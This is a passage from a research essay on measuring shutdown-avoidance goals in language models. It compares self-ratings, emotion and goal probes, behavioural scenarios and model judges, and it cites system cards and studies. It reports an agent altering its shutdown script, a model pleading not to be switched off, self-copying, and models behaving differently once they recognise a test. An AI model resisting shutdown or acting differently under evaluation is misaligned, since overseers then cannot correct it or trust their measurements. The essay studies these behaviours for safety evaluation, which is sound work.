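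A causal link does not make a rating a measure of the state it names. At Post, the rating was more strongly associated with its own state's probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and about 8 would be expected by chance. A finer test, which shuffled the probes among the states, did find a slightly stronger association with the matching probe. The most extreme mismatch was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

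Overlap between the probes explains little of why one state's rating followed another state's probe. The similarity of the two probes' directions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly it did so, and the correlation between their scores accounted for about 11%. Ratings of different states at the same turn correlated at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores at Prior correlated at −0.10.

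A model's rating of itself was also associated with its rating of the user. The association was 0.27 to 0.38, depending on the state, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for a question about how "the assistant" seemed. Some general influence, perhaps how pleasant the conversation is or which digits a model tends to favor, seems to affect every rating. An engineer who asked only about the wish to keep running could not detect this influence.

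Within the Llama and Gemma families, the measures that matter most here did not improve with model size. The association at Prior did not change, and ratings did not become more specific to their own probe. Ratings of different states did become more distinct, and the question's effect on the probe reading shrank with each doubling in size, by 0.28 standard deviations in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma. The study used one wording per state and did not let the models reason before answering. Its largest model is also small by current standards, so these trends are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

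### Anthropic's comparison of ratings with emotion probes

Evidence from much larger models comes from system cards, in which developers report tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards include a section on model welfare, which covers whether the model may have experiences or interests that matter morally. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists self-reports and emotion probes as separate methods. These also concern affect, and the cards do not present the probe readings as measurements of goals.

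Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, compares the model's self-reports with probe readings. Another Claude model ran about 40 interviews on each of 41 questions about Mythos 5's circumstances, such as whether it is conscious and how it regards the retirement of models. When a question touched on something potentially negative, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), averaging 4.51. To build the probes, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations the stories produced.

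Anthropic read 57 emotion probes at the assistant token of the turn in which the model gave its rating, after the request for it, and correlated each with the rating. The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16% of the variance, close to the 13.6% that Martorell and Bianchi found at Post, but it is the best of 57, so the typical probe must have done worse. According to the card, Anthropic often reads activations at the start of the model's turn because the emotion concepts active there predict those in the upcoming response. A correlation with a rating in that same response is therefore partly expected from the choice of position, and it does not show that the rating tracks a state from earlier in the interview.

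The card also compares the levels of the probe readings. Anthropic gave the model each of the 41 questions as a single prompt and compared the readings with those for prompts in which a user was in distress. Joy and tranquility were higher for the questions, and sadness, fear, anger and urgency were lower, which Anthropic describes as in line with the positive ratings. But the questions' calm wording alone could produce that difference. Anthropic warns that the probes respond to surface wording and context, and the readings became more positive when it added a sentence introducing the questions as an interview by its Model Welfare team. It examined the transcripts where ratings and probes diverged most and found no clear sign of suppressed states, but says it would need to better understand how the two are related to be confident.

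One part of the card comes closer to goals, though it uses only the model's statements. Anthropic selected three long, therapy-style conversations in which the model had drifted from its usual character. In one, it pleaded not to be switched off. Anthropic found such drift uncommon in this model. When Anthropic added the interview questions to the end of these conversations, the model rated its circumstances lower than it had in the ordinary interviews. A stated wish to keep running can therefore come from the preceding conversation, and a single transcript cannot show whether the wish would last beyond it.

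Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic in these evaluations to check its self-reports against its internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives an average self-rating of 4.41 but has no section on emotion probes in its welfare chapter. In 93.9% of responses, Mythos 5.1 said it might be answering positively only because of its training. Reading a probe before asking for the rating would keep the answer from influencing the probe reading, but it would not rule out a training effect, since training could have shaped the internal state as well.

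### Whether the model knows more than an observer

Reading the activations before asking the question deals with the timing, but it does not show that the self-report adds anything to what an outsider could work out. The outside reader described earlier had only a transcript. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the observer a training record of how the model behaves, which is far more information.

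The researchers asked models about their own hypothetical behavior, for example what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then checked the answers by running the prompt separately. Models did poorly without training on this task, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct answers about itself. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behavior. If the record of the first model's behavior contained everything needed to predict it, the second model should have done about as well.

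On held-out datasets, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2%. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior, but it was not trained on any questions about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

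The advantage did not extend to everything. Models failed to beat a simple baseline when predicting properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give up its answer when a user pushed back. It was 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's past behavior, was 76.5% accurate. This result matters most for studying goals, because that tendency is closer to a lasting disposition than the second character of a reply is.

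Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, in which it internally computes what it would output and then reads off the property it was asked about. If so, a self-report with genuine inside access is less independent of behavior, because the same process produces both the choice and the prediction. Suppose the route-planning model alters its script because its instructions are ambiguous. Asked what it would do, it would simulate the same misunderstanding and correctly predict that it would alter the script. The two measures would agree, but not because the model wants to stay switched on.

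In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) respond to a different claim, that a model introspects whenever an internal state causes it to describe that state accurately. They compare this to showing a patient a thermometer reading taken while he slept. He can report his fever correctly, but so could anyone else who saw the reading. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

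They tested this with sampling temperature, asking GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini Flash to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the prompt and the sentence, and none did better than chance.

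Temperature is a hard case for introspection, however, because it acts in the sampling routine, after the forward pass has finished. The activations therefore contain no information about it beyond what the earlier tokens reveal, and a model's failure to report it is weak evidence about states that the activations do encode. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a negative conclusion about linguistic knowledge, some of which models plainly have. They acknowledge that Binder and colleagues found privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible because Binder and colleagues tested what models can learn to predict with training, while Song and colleagues tested what models report without it. Engineers who simply ask a model about its goals are relying on reports made without such training.

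### A procedure for the shutdown scenarios

The engineers need a reading from after the model learns of the shutdown but before it acts or answers their questions. To get one, they can wait until the model finds the shutdown message, then have a dispatcher ask it to list tomorrow's first five stops, a routine request. The engineers save the conversation at the end of that list and make five copies. In one, the model gets access to the shutdown script and acts. In two others, they ask how much it wants to keep running, on a scale where 9 is the strongest wish in one copy and the weakest in the other. In the fourth, they ask how long its last message was. In the fifth, the dispatcher makes another routine request.

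| Reading | Position | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Average over the list of stops | The reading to correlate with the rating and the choice |
| Start | First token of the list | Shows whether one token gives the same result as an average |
| Next | First token of the reply to the ordinary request | Shows how much scores change without a rating question |
| Post | First token of the answer about wanting to keep running | Shows what the question and the coming answer add |
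| Neutral Post | First token of the answer about length | Shows how far any question moves the score |

The same caution applies to behavior. The forward pass that generates the first token of an action is already producing the choice, so a probe read there may detect the upcoming action. A model may also have settled on an action while it was still listing stops. A probe could fairly detect that, because the intention would have existed before the choice.

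The copy with the reversed scale tests for one kind of leak, in which the probe at Post responds to the size of the digit rather than the meaning of the answer. If this happens, the probe's correlation with the stated wish will be positive on the ordinary scale and negative on the reversed one. If the probe responds to the meaning, the sign will stay the same, but the reading still comes too late to count as separate evidence. Suppose the correlation between probe and rating is 0.40 at Post and 0.10 at Prior. The engineers should report 0.10 as the agreement between the two measures and include the 0.40 only to show how timing affects the correlation.

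The engineers also need to check that their measures are specific to a wish to keep running. They can ask the model how much the dispatcher wants the system to keep running, and fit a second probe for something a shutdown notice could easily trigger, such as urgency. If the model's rating of its own wish correlates as strongly with the urgency probe or with its rating of the dispatcher's wish as with the first probe, the engineers have measured something more general. Any steering test should include at least 20 random directions of the same length as the one being tested.

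To find out whether the tested model's self-report draws on information beyond its observed choices, the engineers can give that model and another developer's model the same record of the tested model's choices in 150 scenarios, then have both predict its choices in new scenarios. With 50 new scenarios and accuracy near 60%, the difference between the two models' accuracies has a standard error of about 10 percentage points if their errors are independent, so a 10-point advantage could easily be chance. With 400 new scenarios, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

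A probe reading taken before the question is asked still comes from the same scenario as the choice and the rating, so a vivid shutdown message can raise all three measures.

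## Giving each measure its own scenarios

If engineers write separate scenarios for each measure, a vivid shutdown message can raise only one of a model's three scores. Vividness is one of several scenario features that can change a score even if the model has no corresponding lasting goal.

Wording can also affect scores. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, a 2026 paper, gave models psychological questionnaires under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little, while those of other models shifted more. Answer position matters too. If altering the shutdown script is option B in every scenario, a model that tends to pick B will appear to avoid shutdown.

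The topic of a test question can suggest the expected answer. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs*, an opinion piece, discusses a question in which a tourist chooses between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. A web search suggested that almost no one but animal advocates discusses the two side by side, so a model can pick the sanctuary by completing a familiar pattern, without any general tendency to protect animals. A tidy dilemma with two options also looks like an exam, and a model that recognizes it as one may give the answer it expects a grader to approve. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

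### How much agreement shared scenarios add

Suppose the engineers test 50 models and average each measure over its scenarios. The averages differ between models for three reasons. First, the models differ in the goal, with a variance of 0.1. Second, each scenario raises some models' scores more than others', perhaps because one model treats the shutdown message as a fault to fix and another treats it as routine. This model-by-scenario variance is 2 for a single scenario. Third, each measure has a private variance of 0.1 from stable habits that affect only that measure, such as giving low ratings. A scenario that raises every model's score equally does not affect the correlation between the measures.

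Averaging over ten scenarios divides the model-by-scenario variance by ten, to 0.2, so each average has a total variance of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. If both measures use the same ten scenarios, they share the goal and model-by-scenario variance and correlate at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If they use different scenarios, they share only the goal variance and correlate at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

| Scenarios per measure | Both measures use the same scenarios | Each measure has its own |
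|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both columns approach 0.50 as the number of scenarios grows. Sharing scenarios between measures therefore distorts results most in studies with few scenarios, which are common when each scenario is a long task in a simulated workplace.

The calculation assumes that a scenario's quirk affects both measures equally. If a scenario's effects on the choice and on the rating correlate at 0.5, ten shared scenarios give a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.75. If the effects correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the measures is zero, so sharing scenarios hides the goal.

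Google's situational tests show that the assumption can fail. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, which are personality traits rather than goals. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires as advice that a chatbot might give. For each statement, a language model wrote 16 short dilemmas in which a user asks for advice, with one option that fits the statement and one that opposes it. After human checks, 2,357 dilemmas remained. The researchers had 25 models advise on the dilemmas and rate their agreement with the statements, so the two measures shared content by design.

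The measures still disagreed. Every model rated itself below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness, but most gave impulsive advice in more than half of the dilemmas. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably predict advice that fit it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. The dilemmas seem to reflect the statements, since reviewers rejected 8% of them, compared with 87% when the researchers secretly paired dilemmas with the wrong statements.

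The models rated a general statement with a number and gave free-text advice on a specific case, so the measures shared a topic but not the details of each dilemma or the form of the answer. Sharing a topic did not make the measures agree in these conditions. The paper concludes that self-reports cannot forecast behavior, while the shorter post by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) on Google's research blog mentions only "potential limitations" and leaves the wider debate open.

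The study's main comparison of ratings with advice left out dilemmas where at least 70% of people preferred the same action, because a model may follow a strong social norm regardless of its own tendency. The engineers could likewise drop scenarios in which nearly everyone would agree that the model should let itself be switched off.

### More scenarios from the same family

Separate scenarios are not necessarily independent if they share a structure. For example, Lu and colleagues' 1,000 test cases all set a safe choice against a risky one, and a model may respond to that structure itself rather than to the details of each case.

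Suppose the example also has a model-by-family variance of 0.2, because some models are more inclined than others to pick the dramatic option in any two-way dilemma. The engineers give each measure different scenarios, but draw them all from one family. With ten scenarios per measure, the correlation is (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.50. With a hundred, it rises to 0.71, and with an unlimited number it reaches 0.75. Adding scenarios averages out the effects of individual scenarios but not the family's bias, which still accounts for two thirds of the variance the measures share.

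The correlation is 0.24 if each measure has a hundred scenarios from a single family of its own. It is 0.42 if each has ten scenarios from each of ten families that the other measure doesn't use. The number of families therefore matters more than the number of scenarios within a family. The same limit applies to an automated audit that generates many scenarios from a narrow set of seeds.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found this pattern in probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually build such a probe by contrasting activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text with each. He then scored every probe on four small Qwen models. Depending on the pair, the correlation between a model's score and its size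 ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had differed on the sign of that relationship, and both results fall within this range.

He estimated how reliably the scores rank the models with

*reliability = m / (m + w/k + i/n + e/kn)*

where *m* is the variance between models, *w* is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, *i* is the same for different sets of test items, and *e* is the remainder. The study has *k* framing pairs and *n* sets of items. One pair of framings and one set of items give a reliability of 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, because *w* stays in the denominator. An unlimited number of framings, with the number of items unchanged, would raise it to 0.541. These estimates rest on four models, and the figures differed on two other model families, but framings mattered more than items in all three.

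*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a comparable effect in safety scores, which are not measures of goals. It compared models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software that connects a model to tools and structures its work. Differences in how the models ranked from one benchmark to another accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The ranking's reliability was 0.25, but with only five models the interval around that estimate runs from 0 to 0.88.

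### A preference for one end of the scale

A model that tends to choose high numbers, or options with a particular label, can keep doing so when the scenario changes. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from this directional response bias. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference, including behavioral tasks, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

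Their method depends on items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". A respondent who favors high numbers whatever the item says agrees with both. If θ is the respondent's trait, *b* the response bias and *m* the midpoint of the scale, the average answer is θ + *b* on "worry" items and 2*m* − θ + *b* on "cool" items. Across respondents, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of θ. A positive correlation therefore means respondents differ more in bias than in the trait.

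Across five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The bias's share of the two variances is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them still left correlations of +0.55 to +0.74.

The bias also makes instruments look consistent. Models' answers were highly consistent across items on scales where nearly all items were scored in the same direction, but hardly consistent on balanced scales. Across 29 instruments, balance and consistency correlated at −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people. The behavioral tasks showed the same pattern, because their options also have positions and labels. If the risky gamble is always option B, for example, a bias toward B looks like a preference for risk.

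These results concern personality and risk preference, and the bias may be smaller for questions about shutdown or for newer systems. The ten proprietary models averaged a bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open ones and 0.09 for people. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias was more stable within one type of instrument than between self-reports and tasks. A self-report and a behavioral measure should therefore share less bias than two questionnaires do, provided that the behavioral measure is not effectively a questionnaire.

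The engineers can estimate the bias for their own model. Suppose it rates its agreement with "I want to keep running" at 7 on the 0-to-9 scale, and with "I would be content to be switched off" at 5. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers, 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The bias is the average of the answers minus the midpoint, 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the original 7 was 1.5 points too high. Reversing the scale for every question is not enough, since Meyer and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they did so. In the scenarios, the engineers can list altering the script first in half of the cases and last in the other half.

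### Scenarios that look like tests

Separate scenario families help little if they all look like tests. Suppose two models alter the script in 70% of scenarios they take as real and in 10% of those they recognize as tests. One recognizes a fifth of the scenarios as tests and alters the script in 58% overall. The other recognizes four fifths and alters it in only 22%, although its underlying tendency is the same. If models also give lower ratings when they suspect a test, differences in recognition will make behavior and self-report correlate across the 50 models. A probe may also pick up this recognition.

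How often current models recognize tests is uncertain. According to the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute report that more capable models recognize tests more often. The two probe studies reached different conclusions about model size. One covered 15 models and found that larger models scored higher. Noël's correction lowered that study's correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, but he could not run his stronger check on it.

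That check concerns the prompts researchers use to score these probes. The standard set contains 400 prompts, with synthetic multiple-choice questions labeled as testing and real user requests labeled as deployment. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the multiple-choice format, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows it is being tested. But since a word counter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, a language model probably can too.

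The engineers can run the same check on their own material. They collect real dispatch logs, train a word-counting classifier to distinguish them from the shutdown scenarios, and rewrite the scenarios it identifies most easily. A classifier that does very well shows that word counts are enough to tell the scenarios from real logs, but one that does no better than chance would not prove that the model treats the scenarios as real, because the model can also detect that a situation is implausible.

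Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the problem goes deeper than appearance. They criticize tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. An agent built on the same model differs in four respects:

- It receives a stream of emails, files and messages instead of a short description that states the relevant facts.
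- It acts through many small steps instead of picking an option.
- It gets feedback from its environment and adapts.
- Its scaffold gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

They illustrate how the inputs differ with a case close to the engineers' own. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it will. In the agent's version, the same news is one line in a cheerful email about an update, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip. No one mentions copying, so the agent would have to notice that the update affects it and come up with the idea of copying itself.

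Their evidence includes studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They grant that this evidence is preliminary and that it is still an open empirical question how well answers predict an agent's behavior. Their argument covers only behavioral tests, and they don't expect it to extend to measures of a model's internals.

A behavioral score computed from short dilemmas with fixed options is close to a self-report, so part of its agreement with a questionnaire comes from the similarity between the two measures. The engineers should take the behavioral score from an agent working through a realistic evening's routes and the self-report from a separate conversation. If the two disagree, the difference in format may be the reason, and the engineers need a design that can test whether it is.

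### Crossing scenarios with methods

This design varies the scenarios and the methods separately. The engineers sort their scenarios into families that differ in more than surface detail. In one family, a dispatcher mentions a shutdown in passing; in another, a maintenance log lists a scheduled shutdown; in a third, a newer model is about to take over the routes. Different people or different language models should write the families, because one writer's habits can show up in everything they write. The engineers then assign families to measures at random. The probe needs one set of scenarios for fitting and another for scoring, and neither should overlap with the scenarios used for the behavioral score.

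They also run some scenarios with both methods, using copies of the conversation as before, and run each method on two different sets of scenarios. This gives four kinds of correlation across the 50 models. With the variances from the ten-scenario example and no family bias, the correlations are as follows.

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same scenarios** | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Different scenarios** | 0.50 | 0.25 |

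Multiplying each correlation by the total variance of 0.4 gives the variance that two measures share. Measures that use different methods and different scenarios share 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, which is the goal variance. Using the same scenarios adds (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.4 = 0.20, and using the same method adds (0.50 − 0.25) × 0.4 = 0.10. The correlation in the top left corner comes from repeating the same runs, and it falls below 1.00 when answers vary by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, ran every combination three times because a single run cannot separate chance from a real interaction between a model and an item.

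Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is built on splitting variance in this way. A researcher names the object of measurement, here the model, and treats every other choice, such as scenario family or method, as a facet that could have been different. The estimated variance components then show which facet to sample more widely.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the theory to preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the deletion of a model's weights and human oversight. These are stated or hypothetical preferences rather than goals shown across situations, but they are closer to goals than personality traits are. The study measured eight models' preferences about each outcome with five methods, using each method five times. In one method, the model had to choose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted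 that choice. In two others, the model was offered points for accepting an outcome at increasing intensity, and the study recorded where it stopped. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

The forced choice and the prediction of that choice ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But the forced choice correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with the two points-based methods, which correlated with each other at 0.86. Hung concludes that the choice and the prediction are better treated as one instrument. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence that behavior confirms self-report.

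Differences that changed with the method made up 87.6% of the variance in preferences between models, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data with no method effect. Doubling the number of repeats from five to ten would increase the reliability of a model's preference profile from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of methods would increase it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods.

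The figures come from a single-author study done in a research sprint. Its main analysis kept only five of the eight models and dropped Claude, which refused many questions and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question. Hung wrote part of the wording for one of the points methods, and a mistake there could explain the negative correlations. Because each method used its own prompts, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of its wording, whereas the crossed design would.

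The engineers cannot use the crossed design to correlate measures across one model's scenarios, because that requires both measures on each scenario. With one model and separate sets, they can only compare average levels, for example against matched scenarios with no shutdown. Fifty models is also a small sample. A correlation of 0.25 across 50 models has a standard error of about 0.13, so the engineers could tell it from 0.75, but they could not tell 0.45 from 0.55 with that many models. The effect of sharing scenarios is therefore easier to detect with ten scenarios per measure than with a hundred.

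### Whether different scenarios elicit different goals

With separate scenarios, however, the measures may not be measuring the same goal. A model might resist shutdown to finish tonight's routes and have no view about being replaced next month. If the behavioral measure uses the first situation and the self-report uses the second, their correlation may be low because they measure different goals, even if both are accurate.

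Part of the answer is that a tendency confined to one family of scenarios is too narrow to count as a goal. The same variance can be signal in one study and error in another. *Machine individuality* (2026) split 74.9 million ratings of words by ten models into parts. After removing any general lean toward high or low ratings, it treated each model's particular response to particular words as its individuality. The engineers need to average out a model's particular response to one scenario.

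Narrow tendencies can matter. For example, an agent that resists shutdown only while it has work to finish is still a problem. The engineers should decide the scope of the claim before they write any scenarios. If the claim is that the agent avoids shutdown while a task is unfinished, every scenario family should include an unfinished task, and the families should differ in everything else. If the claim is that it avoids shutdown even after its task is done, no family should include an unfinished task.

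The correlations within each method show whether a low correlation between methods comes from the scenarios or from the measures.

| Behavior across two scenario sets | Self-report across two sets | Behavior with self-report, different sets | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Both measures pick up something lasting that they largely share |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Each measure is stable, but they measure different things |
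| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The behavior is stable and the self-report is not |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The sets elicit different goals, or no goal |

The objection holds only in the last row. There the engineers can narrow the scope and try again with new families, but they should count the attempts, because if they keep narrowing the scope, the measures will eventually agree by chance.

Hung's results for single outcomes suggest that different methods can agree when there is something to agree on. Across the same five methods, the reliability of differences between models was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.75 for the properties of a successor model, 0.31 for shutdown and zero for the deletion of weights. It is less clear why the methods agreed about oversight. Developers train models in what to say about it, and if those trained answers differ between developers, the differences would also persist across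 methods.

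## Scoring behavior without a judge that shares the model's biases

Measuring behavior requires scoring transcripts of what a model did. Researchers could read a few dozen themselves, but 50 models running 200 scenarios each produce 10,000. For that many, they usually have another language model, called a judge, rate each one. The judge has probably learned from much of the same text as the model it rates, and its developers have probably trained it to be a similar kind of assistant.

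Suppose a model alters its shutdown script and notes that it did so "to protect tonight's deliveries". A judge model whose training favors the same excuse may rate the act as diligence instead of resistance to shutdown. In a separate conversation, the tested model denies any wish to keep running. The behavioral and self-report measures then both give low scores for resistance to shutdown. Using separate scenarios and conversations doesn't prevent this agreement, because the shared error comes from training.

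### People and judges rate the same replies

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) compared self-reports with both kinds of rater. This 25-model study, whose verbosity and deference results came up earlier, measured conversational traits, not goals. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about how language models behave and gave each item to each model 30 times. He derived five traits from the answers to the 240 agree-or-disagree items: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

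In the behavioral test, each model answered 20 prompts that read like ordinary user messages, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and at least two people rated nearly every one of those. People and judges rated the replies on the same five statements. The statement for responsiveness was that the AI responded to the user's specific situation instead of giving a generic answer.

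| Correlation across 25 models | Self-report with people | Self-report with judges | People with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five traits | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, and the models' self-reports matched neither. On responsiveness, however, the self-reports matched the judges fairly well (0.53). A study that used only judges would have reported this as evidence that models describe their own responsiveness accurately.

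Human raters often disagreed about the same reply, but the models had a median of 37 ratings each, and the averages for responsiveness had a reliability of 0.47. After correcting for noise in both measures, Contreras estimates the correlation between self-report and human ratings at 0.26, still about half the uncorrected correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings.

### A lower limit on the third correlation

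Contreras checked whether responsiveness alone could explain all three correlations. Let *s*, *j* and *h* be the loadings of the self-report, the judges and the human raters on a single common factor, and suppose that nothing else links the three. The correlations are then

*r(S,J) = sj*,  *r(J,H) = jh*,  *r(S,H) = sh*

Multiplying the first two gives *j² · sh*. A loading on a standardized score cannot exceed 1, so *j²* is at most 1. If no loading is negative, it follows that

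*r(S,H) ≥ r(S,J) · r(J,H)*

For responsiveness, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.53 × 0.59, which Contreras reports as 0.32 from unrounded figures. The observed correlation between self-report and human ratings is 0.18, which is lower, so the single-factor account fails on these estimates. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the difference, because it lowers *h*, which shrinks both sides in the same proportion.

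The same algebra gives a minimum for how much of the 0.53 correlation comes from something other than the trait. If the judges and the self-report share an error source that does not affect the human raters, the trait still contributes *sj* to their correlation. This equals *(sh)(jh)/h²*, which is largest when *h* is smallest. Because *j* cannot exceed 1, *h* must be at least 0.59. The trait therefore contributes at most 0.18 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.31, and the shared source contributes at least 0.22.

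With 25 models, these estimates are too uncertain to be conclusive. Contreras estimated the gap between 0.18 and the limit at −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to +0.07. Since the interval includes zero, sampling error alone could have produced the violation. If the gap stayed at −0.14, the interval would exclude zero only with nearly 60 models, or more if some came from the same developers, as they did here. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.042, but that test covered only one of five traits and was not corrected for multiple comparisons.

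The result has also weakened since the first analysis, in which Contreras found a correlation of 0.04 between self-report and human ratings and rejected the single factor outright. He later found that he had averaged the questionnaire items without reversing the scores of those worded in the opposite direction, including 11 of the 29 for responsiveness.

Even a well-established violation would not show whether the human ratings are wrong or the judges and self-reports are. The judges and self-reports might both reflect a real quality that people who each rated only six replies miss. Contreras prefers the human ratings because people were not, like the judges, trained on text, which is a reason to expect fewer shared errors.

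Passing the check is weak reassurance too. In the engineers' earlier case, shared error produces four fifths of the 0.45 correlation between self-report and judged behavior, and each measure has a goal loading of 0.3. Human ratings with a goal loading of 0.7 and no shared error would correlate with each measure at 0.21. That is well above the limit of 0.45 × 0.21, or about 0.09, so the data would pass easily. The check detects a shared error only when the judges' scores also correlate strongly with the human ratings.

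Any shared source behind self-report and judge scores on responsiveness is not simple formatting. When Contreras removed the influence of reply length, formatting marks and exclamation marks, the correlation between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.67. He suggests that training gives models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. For a goal study, the equivalent would be a common standard of what a safe assistant says about shutdown.

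### How often language models make the same mistakes

On factual and reasoning tasks, where a trusted answer exists, researchers can measure how far different models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, even after controlling for shared developers, between more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

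A judge that makes the same mistake as the tested model marks that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

Using a panel of several judges, the usual remedy, helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

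Some of this overlap could come from items that are ambiguous for everyone. Kohli's simulations accounted for item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, but it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on tasks from the same collection.

Newer and more accurate judges may be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with trusted labels.

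| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

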